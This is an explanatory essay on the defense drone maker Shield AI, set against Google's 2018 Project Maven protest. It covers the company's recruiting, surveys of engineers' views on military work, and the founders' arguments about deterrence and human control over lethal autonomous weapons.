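# Shield AI and Silicon Valley's Turn Toward Defense Work After Google's Project Maven

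## Shield AI's founding and the Google protest over Project Maven

Shield AI is an American company that builds military drones and the software that flies them. Brothers Brandon and Ryan Tseng and an engineer named Andrew Reiter founded it in San Diego in 2015, intending from the start to sell to the military. In 2018, several thousand Google employees pushed their management into giving up Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in drone footage. Shield AI's valuation of nearly $13 billion in 2026 fits the common account that Silicon Valley rejected military work and later accepted it. The company's early years fit that account less well, because its plans to sell to the military predate the Google protest.

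### The founders and their first drone

Brandon Tseng spent seven years in the Navy as a SEAL officer and deployed twice to Afghanistan, where part of his work was going through buildings room by room to find out who was inside. In the Booz Allen interview *Shield AI's Brandon Tseng Discusses AI-Powered Autonomy at Tactical Edge*, he calls this one of the most dangerous missions SEALs carried out. The team often had no idea what was behind the door. It could be a bomb or a gunman, as Fast Company's *How Veterans Turned Entrepreneurs Are Disrupting The Pentagon's Weapons Program* (2017) put it, or a frightened child. Tseng wanted to put the technology then going into self-driving cars on a small drone that would enter first.

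Ryan Tseng had founded a wireless charging company, sold it to Qualcomm and run Qualcomm's charging group for about four years. In *Shield AI's Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, he said he had thought his brother Brandon had an amazing mission but "a dumb business", and had told him to ask a hundred strangers how real the problem was. Brandon agreed on condition that Ryan came too. Ryan was between jobs, so he went, and the interviews changed his mind.

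Neither of the Tseng brothers knew how to build the product, but Reiter more or less did. At Draper, a Boston engineering laboratory that works on national defense, he had worked on navigation without GPS and led a team that built a four-rotor drone to explore on its own. The Tsengs flew to Boston to meet him, and after eight hours the three had outlined a company, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Mission Next*, a profile in the magazine of Reiter's old university. FinSMEs' *Shield AI Raises $10.5M In Series A Funding* (2017) dates the founding to July 2015.

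Their first product was Nova, a small drone that explored a building ahead of soldiers and sent back maps and video. Shield AI says special operations forces first used it in combat in 2018. Mathews (2025) reports in *Shield AI took its drones from the 'Batcave' to the battlefield* that the company has since discontinued Nova.

The software on board, called Hivemind, has lasted longer. It builds a model of the surroundings from the aircraft's sensor data, then uses the model to plan and fly a route. No one steers the aircraft remotely, so it can keep flying after it loses GPS and its radio link. Concrete walls block both signals much as enemy jamming does, so the founders expected that software written for flying inside buildings would later fly much larger aircraft.

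### Raising money for a military startup

Most investors said no. One finally offered $5 million on the condition that Shield AI give up its military mission. Ryan Tseng, who had persuaded Reiter to quit his job by assuring him that the money would come, had to tell him that no other money was available. The company rejected the offer after Reiter, by Tseng's account, said he would rather go out of business trying to do the original work.

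The next offer came a year later, in 2016, and was for $800,000, less than a sixth of the sum they had refused. In *Shield AI*, a company profile on an investment firm's research site, Wang names the investor as David Frankel of Founder Collective, whom Ryan Tseng had taken an overnight bus to Oakland to meet. Homebrew, a firm that invests in very young companies, was another early backer. Its partner Hunter Walk wrote that Homebrew led the seed round, while Wang credits several investors together.

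Shield AI's first customer was the Defense Innovation Unit, an office that the Pentagon set up in 2015 to buy from commercial technology companies. The office was so new that its website gave no address. Brandon Tseng used a reflection in a photograph to work out that it was at Moffett Field, an airfield in Silicon Valley. He took an Uber there and tried to walk in, but the staff sent him home. But by April 2017, the company had contracts with both the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, according to Homebrew's *Shield AI* (2017).

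On 3 April 2017 Shield AI (2017) announced that it had raised $10.5 million in a Series A, usually a startup's first large round of venture capital. Andreessen Horowitz, a leading Silicon Valley venture firm, led the round, and its partner Peter Levine joined the board. The founders often repeat a remark Levine made about the deal, but their versions differ. Ryan says Levine sometimes looks for the dumbest possible investments because they turn out to be either crazy or brilliant. In Masters of Scale's *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army*, a 2026 podcast interview, Brandon recalls Levine telling a Harvard Business School class that he had just backed "the dumbest idea yet". When Brandon called him about it, Levine replied that getting into a stranger's car was a dumb idea too, and that was Uber, and that everybody knew it was really dumb to build defense products with the government.

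Both versions are memories of a joke, so the exact words may not be accurate, but the joke is about the odds of making money, not the ethics of weapons. An investor's written reasoning from the time was also about money. Walk (2017), in *Public Sector Drone*, explains that Homebrew had backed the self-driving car startup Cruise in 2014. General Motors soon bought Cruise, other investors crowded into self-driving cars, and prices rose too high for a seed investor. Homebrew then looked for the next "fringe" use of the same technology and found it in defense, which appealed to Walk partly because no one else was interested.

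### What Google did for Project Maven

Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, started Project Maven in April 2017, the same month Shield AI announced its funding from Andreessen Horowitz. The Pentagon's drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Maven's software was meant to detect as many as 38 categories of objects in the footage, including vehicles. Conger and Cameron made Google's role public on 6 March 2018 in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, which reported that Maven also let the military track individual people as they came and went from different places.

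Google had won its share of the work the previous September. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes a member of Google's defense sales team who called the bidding a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights", with Amazon among the competitors. Google signed through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, rather than directly with the Pentagon, and neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent. According to the emails, the whole deal was worth $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months, and the sales team expected the programme to grow to $250 million a year. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, later told worried employees that the contract was worth only $9 million.

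Google's public description of the work also differed somewhat from the one in its internal papers. A spokesperson said that Google was supplying tools from TensorFlow, its free, open-source machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified images. The spokesperson said the software flagged images for a person to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". According to an internal timeline, Google staff visited Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the product, and engineers worked with the military to improve it, including its user interface. They were also considering harder tasks than detecting, classifying and tracking objects. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the timeline shows engineers building a product for a military customer, which goes beyond supplying free software. Human review also doesn't make the use harmless, since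 the reviewer may be choosing a target.

### The protest and Google's withdrawal

Word of the contract spread inside Google in late February 2018. An engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, drew attention to it in an internal blog post, and colleagues began to worry that the military would use the technology to single out people to kill. They wrote a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which The New York Times published on 4 April. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote. They asked Pichai to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

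The letter's signers also rejected the defense that Google only supplied tools. "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties," they wrote, in a passage that the Software Ethics Casebook reproduces. On this view, a company that knows how a customer intends to use its software shares responsibility for the result, even if others make the final decision.

The New York Times counted more than 3,100 signatures on the protest letter in early April. By mid-May, Gizmodo (2018) reported nearly 4,000 signatures and about a dozen resignations, and in June Firstpost reported more than 4,600 signatures and at least 13 resignations. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then employed about 70,000 people, so even the highest count was only about one in fifteen employees, but the protest was enough to lead Google not to renew its Maven contract.

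On Friday 1 June 2018, Greene told the cloud division's staff that Google would not renew the contract. Work would continue until the contract expired in March 2019, and Google did not promise to avoid other military AI contracts, The Intercept (2018) reported. Greene attributed the decision to the backlash, according to The Next Web's *Google to abandon Project Maven after government contract ends* (2018).

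Six days later, on 7 June, Google published a set of AI principles. They ruled out weapons, other technology whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help to do so, and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". This was narrower than the ban on all warfare technology that employees had asked for. Google wrote that it would continue to work with the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. It also said it would look for more ways to "keep service members and civilians safe", which is almost the same wording Shield AI uses to describe its own mission.

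### Defense-first companies and general technology companies

Shield AI is a defense-first company, founded to sell to the military, while Google is a general technology company that took a military contract. Their military technology was similar. Maven's software looked for objects and people in drone video, and Shield AI was building a drone to find "people and threats" inside buildings.

Eaves (2018), in *Tech workers revolt*, points out that anyone who took a job at Raytheon or Northrop Grumman knew that the job was building war machines. Many of Google's engineers had joined to work on something else, and learned about Maven from a mailing list or the news. One of those who resigned made a similar distinction, telling Gizmodo that Google was not some "little machine-learning startup" in search of clients. The letter, too, is only about what Google should do, although a separate petition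 by tech workers said that tech companies in general should stay out of war.

The two kinds of company also differ in how much they depend on military work for revenue. Google could drop a $15 million contract with little effect on its finances. Shield AI had nothing else to sell, and had already refused $5 million over this issue. A protest like Google's would have found much less support at Shield AI, because engineers who objected to military work had no reason to join.

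### One timeline

| Date | Shield AI | Project Maven and Google |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | The Tsengs and Reiter found the company | |
| 2015 | Investors decline; the founders refuse $5 million | |
| 2016 | The founders get an $800,000 term sheet | |
| April 2017 | Andreessen Horowitz leads a $10.5 million round (announced 3 April) | The Pentagon starts Project Maven |
| September 2017 | | Google wins its part of the contract |
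| 6 March 2018 | | Gizmodo reveals Google's role |
| 4 April 2018 | | The New York Times reports the employees' letter |
| Mid-May 2018 | | Gizmodo reports about a dozen resignations |
| 1 June 2018 | | Google tells staff it will not renew |
| 7 June 2018 | | Google publishes its AI principles |
| March 2019 | | Google's contract ends |

Contrary to the usual account, the Google protest can't explain why investors turned Shield AI away, since they were doing so well over a year before Project Maven existed. The company's first large venture investment came eleven months before the public learned of Google's role in Maven, so those investors weren't waiting for the anger at Google to fade.

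People who were there have confused Shield AI's early days with the later Google protests. When asked in 2025 why a defense startup had looked like a bad idea in 2015, Ryan Tseng said he thought "the Maven thing" was going on at Google at the time and that there was a letter, but the letter dates from 2018. Mathews places the founding "not long before" the protests, though the gap was more than two and a half years. Brandon Tseng's memory is more accurate. When his podcast host suggested in 2026 that Silicon Valley had once shunned defense technology over fears of autonomous weapons, he replied that in 2015 people "couldn't even shun it because no one was talking about it."

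The doubts that investors raised with the Tseng brothers were mostly about returns. In a tenth-anniversary post, Shield AI (2025) recalls that many investors called the mission a liability, and that the prevailing wisdom held that a company couldn't grow large in defense. Ryan Tseng remembers investors dismissing Palantir and SpaceX, which already sold to the government, because billionaires had started them.

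Moral discomfort may have played a part. An investor with either worry could have attached that condition to the $5 million. In autumn 2017, before any protest, Google's Eric Schmidt spoke of a "general concern in the tech community" that the military would use its products to kill people incorrectly. Most of the evidence about the investors' motives also comes from the founders and their backers, who have reason to favor an account in which everyone else was wrong.

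The account has a similar problem when it uses Google to represent a Silicon Valley that refused the military. Google's management had competed for Maven for five months and hoped to win much more work like it. Schmidt, who was Alphabet's executive chairman until shortly before the protest, chaired a Pentagon advisory board. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) notes that more than 100 companies came to an industry event about Maven in October 2017. The refusal came from Google's employees, and it constrained the company only temporarily. Fortune (2026) reports that by 2026 Google had agreed to classified military work over the objections of close to 600 staff. Maven continued without Google, and The Intercept (2019) soon linked it to Anduril, another defense-first startup.

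If the protest affected Shield AI, it probably did so more through engineers than investors. The company already had its funding by the spring of 2018, but it needed software engineers, and it was publishing posts to recruit them in June, the month Google withdrew from Maven.

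## How Shield AI recruited engineers

On 12 June 2018, five days after Google published its AI principles, Shield AI posted *How We Hire The Best* (2018) on its website. A recruiter who had left the consulting firm McKinsey wrote the post, which described the company's hiring methods. Shield AI had loosened the requirements in its job adverts, and its interviewers now asked only a few open questions and then kept quiet. They were looking for potential, because the company believed it could teach skills but not "determination and grit". More posts followed through October, most of them by employees explaining why they had joined.

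### The appeals in the 2018 posts

Most of the writers mentioned the company's mission. In *State-of-the-Art Innovation* (21 June 2018), a Carnegie Mellon robotics graduate described how powerful it felt to know that the work would "help to protect lives". The mission was more personal for veterans. One, who had gone from the Navy to business school, wrote in *A Focus on Teamwork* (October 2018) that the product would help "protect people I know personally". *Meaningful Work with Significant Application* (October 2018) is by another veteran, who had deployed to Afghanistan in 2013 and faced many of the same problems there as Brandon Tseng.

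The Carnegie Mellon graduate also wanted to do research that people would use. Jobs at established tech companies had felt too far from the frontier, and two years in a research lab had lacked "that feeling of actually putting a product into someone's hands". An engineer who had spent eleven years at a Navy research centre gave a similar reason in *On Machine Intelligence at Shield AI* (October 2018). This engineer first came to Shield AI once a week for six months as a contractor, and kept finding that the robot flew more smoothly or could avoid a new kind of obstacle.

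Other employees wrote mostly about what the job did for them. In *My Job Makes Me Smarter* (27 June 2018), a recent graduate compared learning early in a career to compound interest and asked, "Why cruise the linear when you can ride the exponential?" The Afghanistan veteran, who had been an intern in the summer of 2017, wrote frankly about working 12 to 16 hours a day for less money than business school classmates earned at large companies. In return, the veteran had talented teammates, a lot to learn and a gym on the roof.

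The technical appeal is clearest in Shield AI's August 2018 interview *What is State Estimation in Robotics?* State estimation is how a robot uses its sensors to work out where it is. The engineer's group wanted "truly anytime, anywhere navigation and mapping" without GPS, and making that work every time was much harder than making it work in a demonstration. When a failure came from missing information, such as when an ordinary camera was used in the dark, the group tried new sensors. Otherwise, the engineers looked for the wrong assumption in their model. They avoided patching each failure separately because the patches would accumulate and conflict.

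A roboticist could enjoy that problem without caring much about the military. Shield AI also hired people from well outside defense. It asked one of them, Alex Rozgo, who had been a game developer for more than twenty years, what had attracted him to the company's "hard problems".

### What the posts left out

None of the posts quoted above mentions Google, Project Maven or weapons. The recruiter gave the mission as a reason for leaving McKinsey but never explained what the mission was. The Carnegie Mellon graduate wrote about protecting lives without mentioning the military, so a reader who knew nothing about Shield AI might not have realized that it did military work.

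In Shield AI's *Meet Our Leaders* (2018), an interview dated 27 June, Ryan Tseng said he had never imagined working in national security before his brother persuaded him. He predicted that the company would become "a leader in the national security space". He talked about protecting service members and innocent civilians but didn't mention Google or Maven.

The vaguer posts probably didn't mislead many applicants. Shield AI's *Autonomy Engineer*, an undated advert for a navigation and mapping job, opens with the mission "to protect service members and civilians". The product at the time was Nova, a scouting drone, so the company had less to explain about weapons than it would now. But because the posts didn't mention weapons, an engineer who liked the robotics but worried about where it would lead would have found nothing in them about that concern.

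No available source shows that the posts were meant to appeal to engineers whom Google had just upset, although the timing would fit, and there is no known 2018 interview in which the founders discussed the protest. At least three of the writers had joined before March 2018, when the public learned of Google's role in Maven. When they wrote their posts, the Carnegie Mellon graduate had been at Shield AI for a year, the writer who made the compound interest comparison for six months, and the state estimation engineer for about two years. The company also had its 2017 funding to spend, and hiring was an obvious use for it.

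Protesters who had threatened to leave Google over its work analyzing drone footage were unlikely to want jobs at a military drone company. If the episode helped Shield AI recruit, it more likely attracted engineers who disagreed with the protest, though the posts don't openly appeal to them either.

### Consent and self-selection

Unlike Google's engineers, Shield AI's recruits had chosen military work when they applied. Tyler Breisacher left Google over Maven on 20 April 2018 after more than six years there, so he had joined at least five years before the Pentagon started the programme. He told Business Insider that he believed the company's values had changed.

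A similar dispute broke out in 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". For *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026) interviewed Laura Nolan, a former Google engineer who had resigned over Maven. Laura Nolan was not surprised that people working on a general-purpose technology were uneasy. She said they suddenly found themselves working for a defense contractor, which they weren't "necessarily expecting".

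Engineers who choose to join a defense company consent to its work, which answers the complaint about surprise but not the complaint that the work does harm. The person a drone is watching has not agreed to anything, however willing the engineer is. Google's critics have often held both objections. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told Beatrice Nolan that things the researcher had worked to improve might now be used "in very different ways with not enough oversight to harm people".

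Self-selection also means that a lack of protest among employees is weak evidence that the work is acceptable. If the people most likely to object never join the company, few employees will object, whether or not there are good reasons to.

It is also unclear how much of Shield AI's later work its early recruits had agreed to. In 2018 the product was a small drone that looked inside buildings. Shield AI later bought the maker of the V-BAT, a surveillance drone that takes off and lands vertically and can find targets for other weapons. Ryan Tseng told CSIS in 2025 that the V-BAT had flown more than 170 sorties in Ukraine, many of which led to successful strikes. The company is now developing the X-BAT, an autonomous fighter jet.

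The founders had planned from the start to move to larger aircraft, so a careful recruit could have expected some of this. But an engineer who joined to keep soldiers from walking into an ambush did not clearly agree to help locate targets. That engineer can quit, as Google's engineers could, but has less chance than they did of moving to a civilian project within the company.

### How many engineers were reluctant

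Shield AI needed engineers who were willing to do military work. In the spring of 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to measure reluctance to do such work by emailing a survey to about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies. It got 160 responses, a rate of 4%. According to *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), 38% of those who answered the main question felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Defense Department, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative.

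Respondents' willingness depended heavily on the kind of project. Each read about one hypothetical contract and said whether they would work on it. Of those asked about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing, compared with 42% of those asked about giving American soldiers augmented-reality headsets in battle. Only 19 people read about the headsets, so the 42% is eight people, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to two-thirds. A headset also isn't a weapon, and fewer people might have been willing to work on an armed drone.

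When Aiken and colleagues asked for the best reason to take such work, about 65% of respondents wrote about doing good. From a list of benefits, they most often picked interesting problems. The most common reason against it, which 59% gave in their own words, was causing harm. Shield AI's posts from two years earlier had relied heavily on doing good and interesting problems, and had not addressed harm.

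At least 95% of the people contacted did not reply, so those who did may have differed from the rest. The researchers removed references to defense from some of the invitations and found no clear change in the response rate, which is mildly reassuring, but they called their results only a first step. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, a later summary, gives slightly different figures for the same survey, with 164 responses and a rate of 1.4%.

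RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, ran a larger survey in 2021. Software engineers at big Silicon Valley companies and defense contractors, along with graduates of leading computer science departments, sent 1,178 responses, a response rate of 1.1%. Most were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, according to CSET, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. The headline of Edwards (2022), *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*, fairly summarizes RAND's overall conclusion. RAND asked what people were comfortable with and CSET asked what they would be willing to do, but neither tracked whether anyone accepted or turned down a job.

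Even the most pessimistic of these results would have left Shield AI with people to hire. If only a fifth of AI engineers were willing to work on battlefield projects, Google would have had a serious problem, because it needed to keep the engineers it already employed, but a startup hiring in small numbers could have recruited from that fifth. Specialists would have been harder to recruit. Ryan Tseng said of people with doctorates in AI and robotics that "there are only so many of those people in the world."

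More recent evidence is about protest rather than hiring. The 2026 letter at Google had about a thousand signatures by early May, according to the DeepMind researcher, compared with more than 4,600 in 2018. That may mean fewer employees object, but Laura Nolan offered other explanations: layoffs have weakened workers' bargaining position, and after Maven, Google shut down its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, which made organising harder. The DeepMind researcher added that many employees didn't know about the deal.

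Some people still leave over the issue. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a researcher describes spending months asking senior people to help preserve the laboratory's commitment against "killer robots", which nearly all of them declined to do.

### Applicants and staff numbers

In Shield AI's *Mission First, People Always* (2022), a human resources leader wrote that more than 1,800 people had applied for that summer's internships and the company had hired fewer than 1% of them, which is fewer than 20 interns. The writer called this a "strong indicator" of the company's appeal and contrasted its "purpose over perks" with the comfort of a "Big 5" tech company. One of the interns, Brett Fehr of Purdue University, said he came because the engineering was more complex than what he had seen elsewhere and the work served a good cause.

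The acceptance rate is weak evidence that the pitch worked, because it depends on the number of places as well as the number of applicants, and students often apply for many internships at once. The post doesn't include better evidence, such as how many people turned down offers and why, or whether applications rose after the company changed its message.

Shield AI grew from three people in 2015 to more than 1,000 by June 2025, according to the founders' tenth-anniversary post on the company's website. GoFractional, a site about hiring part-time executives, has an undated estimate of 1,831 employees, up 438 in six months, with engineers making up 43% of the total. An undated page on Andreessen Horowitz's job board lists 688 openings at Shield AI, from London to Taipei.

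These numbers don't show that the pitch caused the growth, because too much else changed at the same time. Some employees came from acquired companies, including Martin UAV, which made the V-BAT, and Heron Systems, whose software had beaten human fighter pilots in simulated dogfights. The company could also afford to hire far more people. In March, Shield AI (2026) announced $2 billion in new financing and a plan to buy the simulation company Aechelon. In November, Shield AI's *Shield to acquire Echodyne in a transaction valued at $5.3 billion* (2026) announced another $2.5 billion at a valuation of $28.8 billion.

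Customers were buying more as well. *Defense startup Shield AI is projecting more than $540 million in revenue* (Mathews, 2026) reports that the company expected revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2026. Brandon Tseng told Mathews that countries around the world were modernising their militaries. With that much money and demand, Shield AI would have hired quickly even with a much less appealing pitch. Pay may have helped too, as one software job on the investor's job board offers $144,000 to $216,000. Layoffs elsewhere in tech probably also made some engineers easier to recruit.

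Shield AI will manufacture the X-BAT in the Seattle area and plans to add 4,000 jobs there by the early 2030s, according to *Shield AI selects Seattle area to build X-BAT autonomous fighter jet* (Cook, 2026). Applicants will know from the start that they would be building a combat aircraft, which was much less obvious to someone reading the company's blog in June 2018.

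## How the founders defended building AI for the military

In its 2018 recruiting posts, Shield AI promised that the work would protect lives but said little about how. Brandon Tseng and Jim Carlson, the company's general counsel, defended the work more fully later, mostly between 2023 and 2026. They argued that drones protect people by gathering information, that large drone forces prevent wars, and that autonomous weapons are coming anyway. Tseng also said that a person will always make the decision to kill, and that the American government should be trusted with the technology.

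### Protecting soldiers and civilians

The protection argument is the company's oldest, and it comes from Tseng's experience searching buildings in Afghanistan. It rests on the assumptions that people die because nobody knows what is behind the door, that a drone can find out, and that soldiers who know more will kill fewer people by mistake. Carlson (2023), who flew more than 100 combat flights in Marine attack helicopters, makes a similar argument about protecting pilots in *AI Engineering and the Ethics of War*. Two pilots went home early from his last deployment, "one to a trauma center and one in a body bag", and he writes that their last missions could now be fully automated.

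Sending a drone into a building first is clearly safer for the soldier behind it. Whether it is safer for everyone else depends on what the soldiers do with the information. In 2026, the host of Masters of Scale mentioned that Israel had used Shield AI's technology in Gaza. He didn't name the product, and Tseng didn't address this. Nova was built for places GPS doesn't reach, such as Gaza's tunnels. A drone that explores a tunnel could spare a soldier an ambush or show that the person at the far end is a hostage. Its pictures could also help an army decide where to drop a bomb. No known public figures show how many lives the drones saved in Gaza or how many deaths they contributed to.

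The record in Ukraine is clearer. A V-BAT located a Russian air-defense system, and Ukrainian forces then destroyed it. Tseng may have been referring to that flight in September 2024, when he told Congress about a V-BAT "strategic targeting mission" flown deep into enemy territory while GPS and communications were jammed (House Armed Services Committee transcript, *Fielding Technology and Innovation*, 2026).

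An air-defense system is a lawful military target, and destroying one makes the sky safer for Ukrainian pilots. But the drone protected people on one side by helping to attack people on the other. Someone who thinks Ukraine is right to defend itself can accept that. This justification depends on the war being just, so it doesn't automatically apply to the next customer.

### Preventing wars

Tseng's larger claim is that AI-piloted aircraft will prevent wars. Tseng (2023), in *U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum on National Security*, said they could be "the greatest military deterrent of our generation" and compared the race to build them with the race for the atomic bomb. In 2026, he told Masters of Scale that the United States has long deterred adversaries by stationing an aircraft carrier near their coast, but that those adversaries now have missiles that outrange the carrier's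 weapons. He said millions of drones would take over the carrier's role. If Ukraine had put even hundreds of thousands of drones on its border a week before the 2022 invasion, he said, "I promise you that Putin would not have invaded."

No one can test that promise, but it would have required a very large force. At the 2024 hearing, Mark Valentine of the drone maker Skydio estimated that the entire Pentagon owned about 5,000 small drones. Tseng's hypothetical Ukrainian force, with a minimum of 200,000, would have been at least 40 times as large. It could not have consisted of V-BATs, because at Tseng's price of about $1 million each, 200,000 of them would cost $200 billion, roughly what Ukraine's whole economy produced in a year before the war. The drones would have had to be far cheaper, probably with a much shorter range.

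Deterrence also depends on what the attacker believes. Russia's leaders expected a quick victory and badly misjudged Ukraine's ability to resist, so they might have misjudged its drones too. Tseng's point is that a huge and visible force could have changed their minds, but it could also have persuaded them to attack sooner, before the force was ready. Russia kept fighting even when Ukraine was using up about 10,000 small drones a month, by Valentine's estimate. A government may find it harder to abandon a war than to decide against starting one, so this doesn't prove that drones would have failed to deter the invasion, but it is a reason to be cautious about promising that they would deter one.

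Cheap drones may also make force easier to use. Tseng says the United States has lost 40 Predator and Reaper drones since October 2023, 26 to the Houthis in Yemen and 14 in the conflict with Iran. At his figure of $40 million each, those aircraft were worth $1.6 billion, but no pilot died or was captured. Losing 40 crewed aircraft would have put far more pressure on a president to explain what they were doing there. Tseng says the V-BAT can do the same job for a fortieth of the price, which would make it even cheaper to keep fighting.

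Tseng replies with a company saying, "The greatest victory requires no war", and the claim that American military dominance has supported 75 years of global growth. This argument depends on the right side having the drones. Tseng expects every modern military to announce a million-drone force within five years, and a force large enough to discourage an invasion could also be used to start one. He also says that China is improving faster than the United States, and if he is right, drones could eventually deter the United States.

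### Building what will come anyway

In July 2023, Carlson wrote that "the weaponization of autonomous systems (and automation of weapons systems) is inevitable." Tseng repeated the sentence word for word in his Senate statement five months later. Both gave the example of a 1980s Tomahawk anti-ship missile that could search for Soviet ships and attack them on its own. Carlson argued that since such weapons already exist, what matters is having an ethical framework for building and using them.

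The forecast that AI weapons will be built whatever one company does doesn't by itself justify helping to build them, because the fact that a harm will happen anyway doesn't normally excuse joining in. A serious argument for taking part is that if careful engineers stay away, careless ones will build the weapons, or China will build better ones. But this assumes that participation makes a difference. If Shield AI can influence how these weapons turn out by building them, other people may be able to influence them by refusing to build them or by negotiating limits.

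The Tomahawk example also gives the founders only limited support. Tseng wrote that people were skeptical of the missile at first and that it is now "a generally trusted technology". It shows that autonomous weapons are not new, but the Navy retired the anti-ship version in the 1990s without ever firing it in combat, which shows that a military can also give up such a weapon.

Land mines are a better test, because a mine also attacks without anyone choosing the victim. Anti-personnel mines were cheap, useful and already widespread when countries agreed to ban them in the Ottawa treaty of 1997. More than 160 countries joined, and most of them destroyed their stocks, so the existence of a weapon doesn't mean every country will keep using it. But the United States, Russia and China never joined. *Shield AI's Founder on Death, Drones in Ukraine, and the AI Weapon* (MacColl, 2024) counts the United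 States among the countries that agreed to the ban, but the United States had only restricted its own use as a matter of policy. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbors of Russia, moved to leave the treaty.

On this evidence, Carlson's forecast is good for large powers and countries that expect to fight them, but poor for other countries. A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to write than the mine ban, because a mine is easy to recognize, while autonomy can be a software setting. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* points out that many existing weapons fit more than one of the Pentagon's categories, depending on their operating mode.

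### Who makes the decision to kill

Tseng says he firmly opposes fully autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without a further human decision. He made decisions about lethal force himself as a SEAL. "That is a human decision and it will always be a human decision," he told MacColl in 2024, adding that the American military agreed. In 2026 he called it "100% a human decision" and said that this was the policy of Shield AI, the Pentagon and NATO.

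The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. Some are exempt, including supervised systems that shoot at equipment, such as incoming missiles, to defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks. Lawfare describes a "widespread misperception", inside and outside the Pentagon, that the directive bans certain weapons, when it only sets out which ones need the extra review.

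The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes NATO's principles as calling for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. They don't require a person to make every lethal decision either. Tseng's claim about actual practice was better supported. MacColl agreed in 2024 that the American military wasn't buying fully autonomous weapons, although nothing stopped companies from developing them.

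When MacColl asked what would happen if the United States changed its position, Tseng called it "a crazy hypothetical" and said no one wanted that. Less than two years later, on 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order doesn't call for the new version to require less human judgment, but it does call for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths.

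The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued for clearer definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. A Senate committee has drafted a bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, as Vincent (2026) reported in December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

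Carlson's position is closer to the directive than Tseng's is. He thinks the main safeguard is the law of war, which requires an attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians and to keep the expected harm to civilians proportionate to the military purpose. He argues that a person can meet those duties with an autonomous weapon by understanding what it can do, how it fails and how to limit where it operates. He compares this with how he used to fire Hellfire missiles. Some missed, but in ways known from testing, so he chose a launch path that kept a miss away from civilians.

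He adds that autonomy can give the operator more control. An operator could tell a weapon to hit a location only if it confirms an enemy military vehicle there, and to abort otherwise. Taking that ability away in the name of human control would be like removing the Hellfire's laser guidance and asking the pilot to do all the aiming.

This is a good argument for the case he chose, where a person has already picked the location and the software can only call off the attack. It is weaker for a weapon that searches an area and picks its own targets, as the old Tomahawk did. A Hellfire that misses lands near a target that a person selected, but software that misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier attacks the bus accurately, and every other drone running the same software may make the same mistake. An enemy who learns what causes such errors can trigger them on purpose, which is one of Gallego's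 concerns. Carlson accepts that the algorithms will be imperfect, but his argument depends on them failing as predictably as a missile does.

Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of Anduril, has gone further than either of them. MacColl reports that he accused America's adversaries of running "a shadow campaign" at the United Nations to talk Western countries out of pursuing AI aggressively, and implied that fully autonomous weapons were no worse than land mines. He presumably meant that a mine can't tell a soldier from a child, while an AI weapon can at least try. That is true, but he is comparing AI weapons with a weapon that most countries have banned, partly because it can't make that distinction.

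Tseng's view sounds much stricter than Luckey's, but it seems less strict in light of how he pictures future war. At the 2024 hearing, he said that swarming would let one person command "hundreds of thousands of drones". In an interview the same month, he told MacColl the number could be a million, and compared it with *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy directs whole fleets in battle. The comparison is awkward because the boy thinks he is playing a training game and doesn't know he is killing anyone.

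Suppose that one person commands a million armed drones, and that over ten minutes 100 of them find a target and need permission to strike. Working without a pause, the commander has six seconds for each decision. If one drone in 1,000 finds a target, rather than one in 10,000, the commander has 0.6 seconds. Tseng himself describes a careful American strike as involving teams of analysts who study the risk to civilians and the odds that the target is really the enemy. A commander with six seconds can do little more than accept the software's recommendation.

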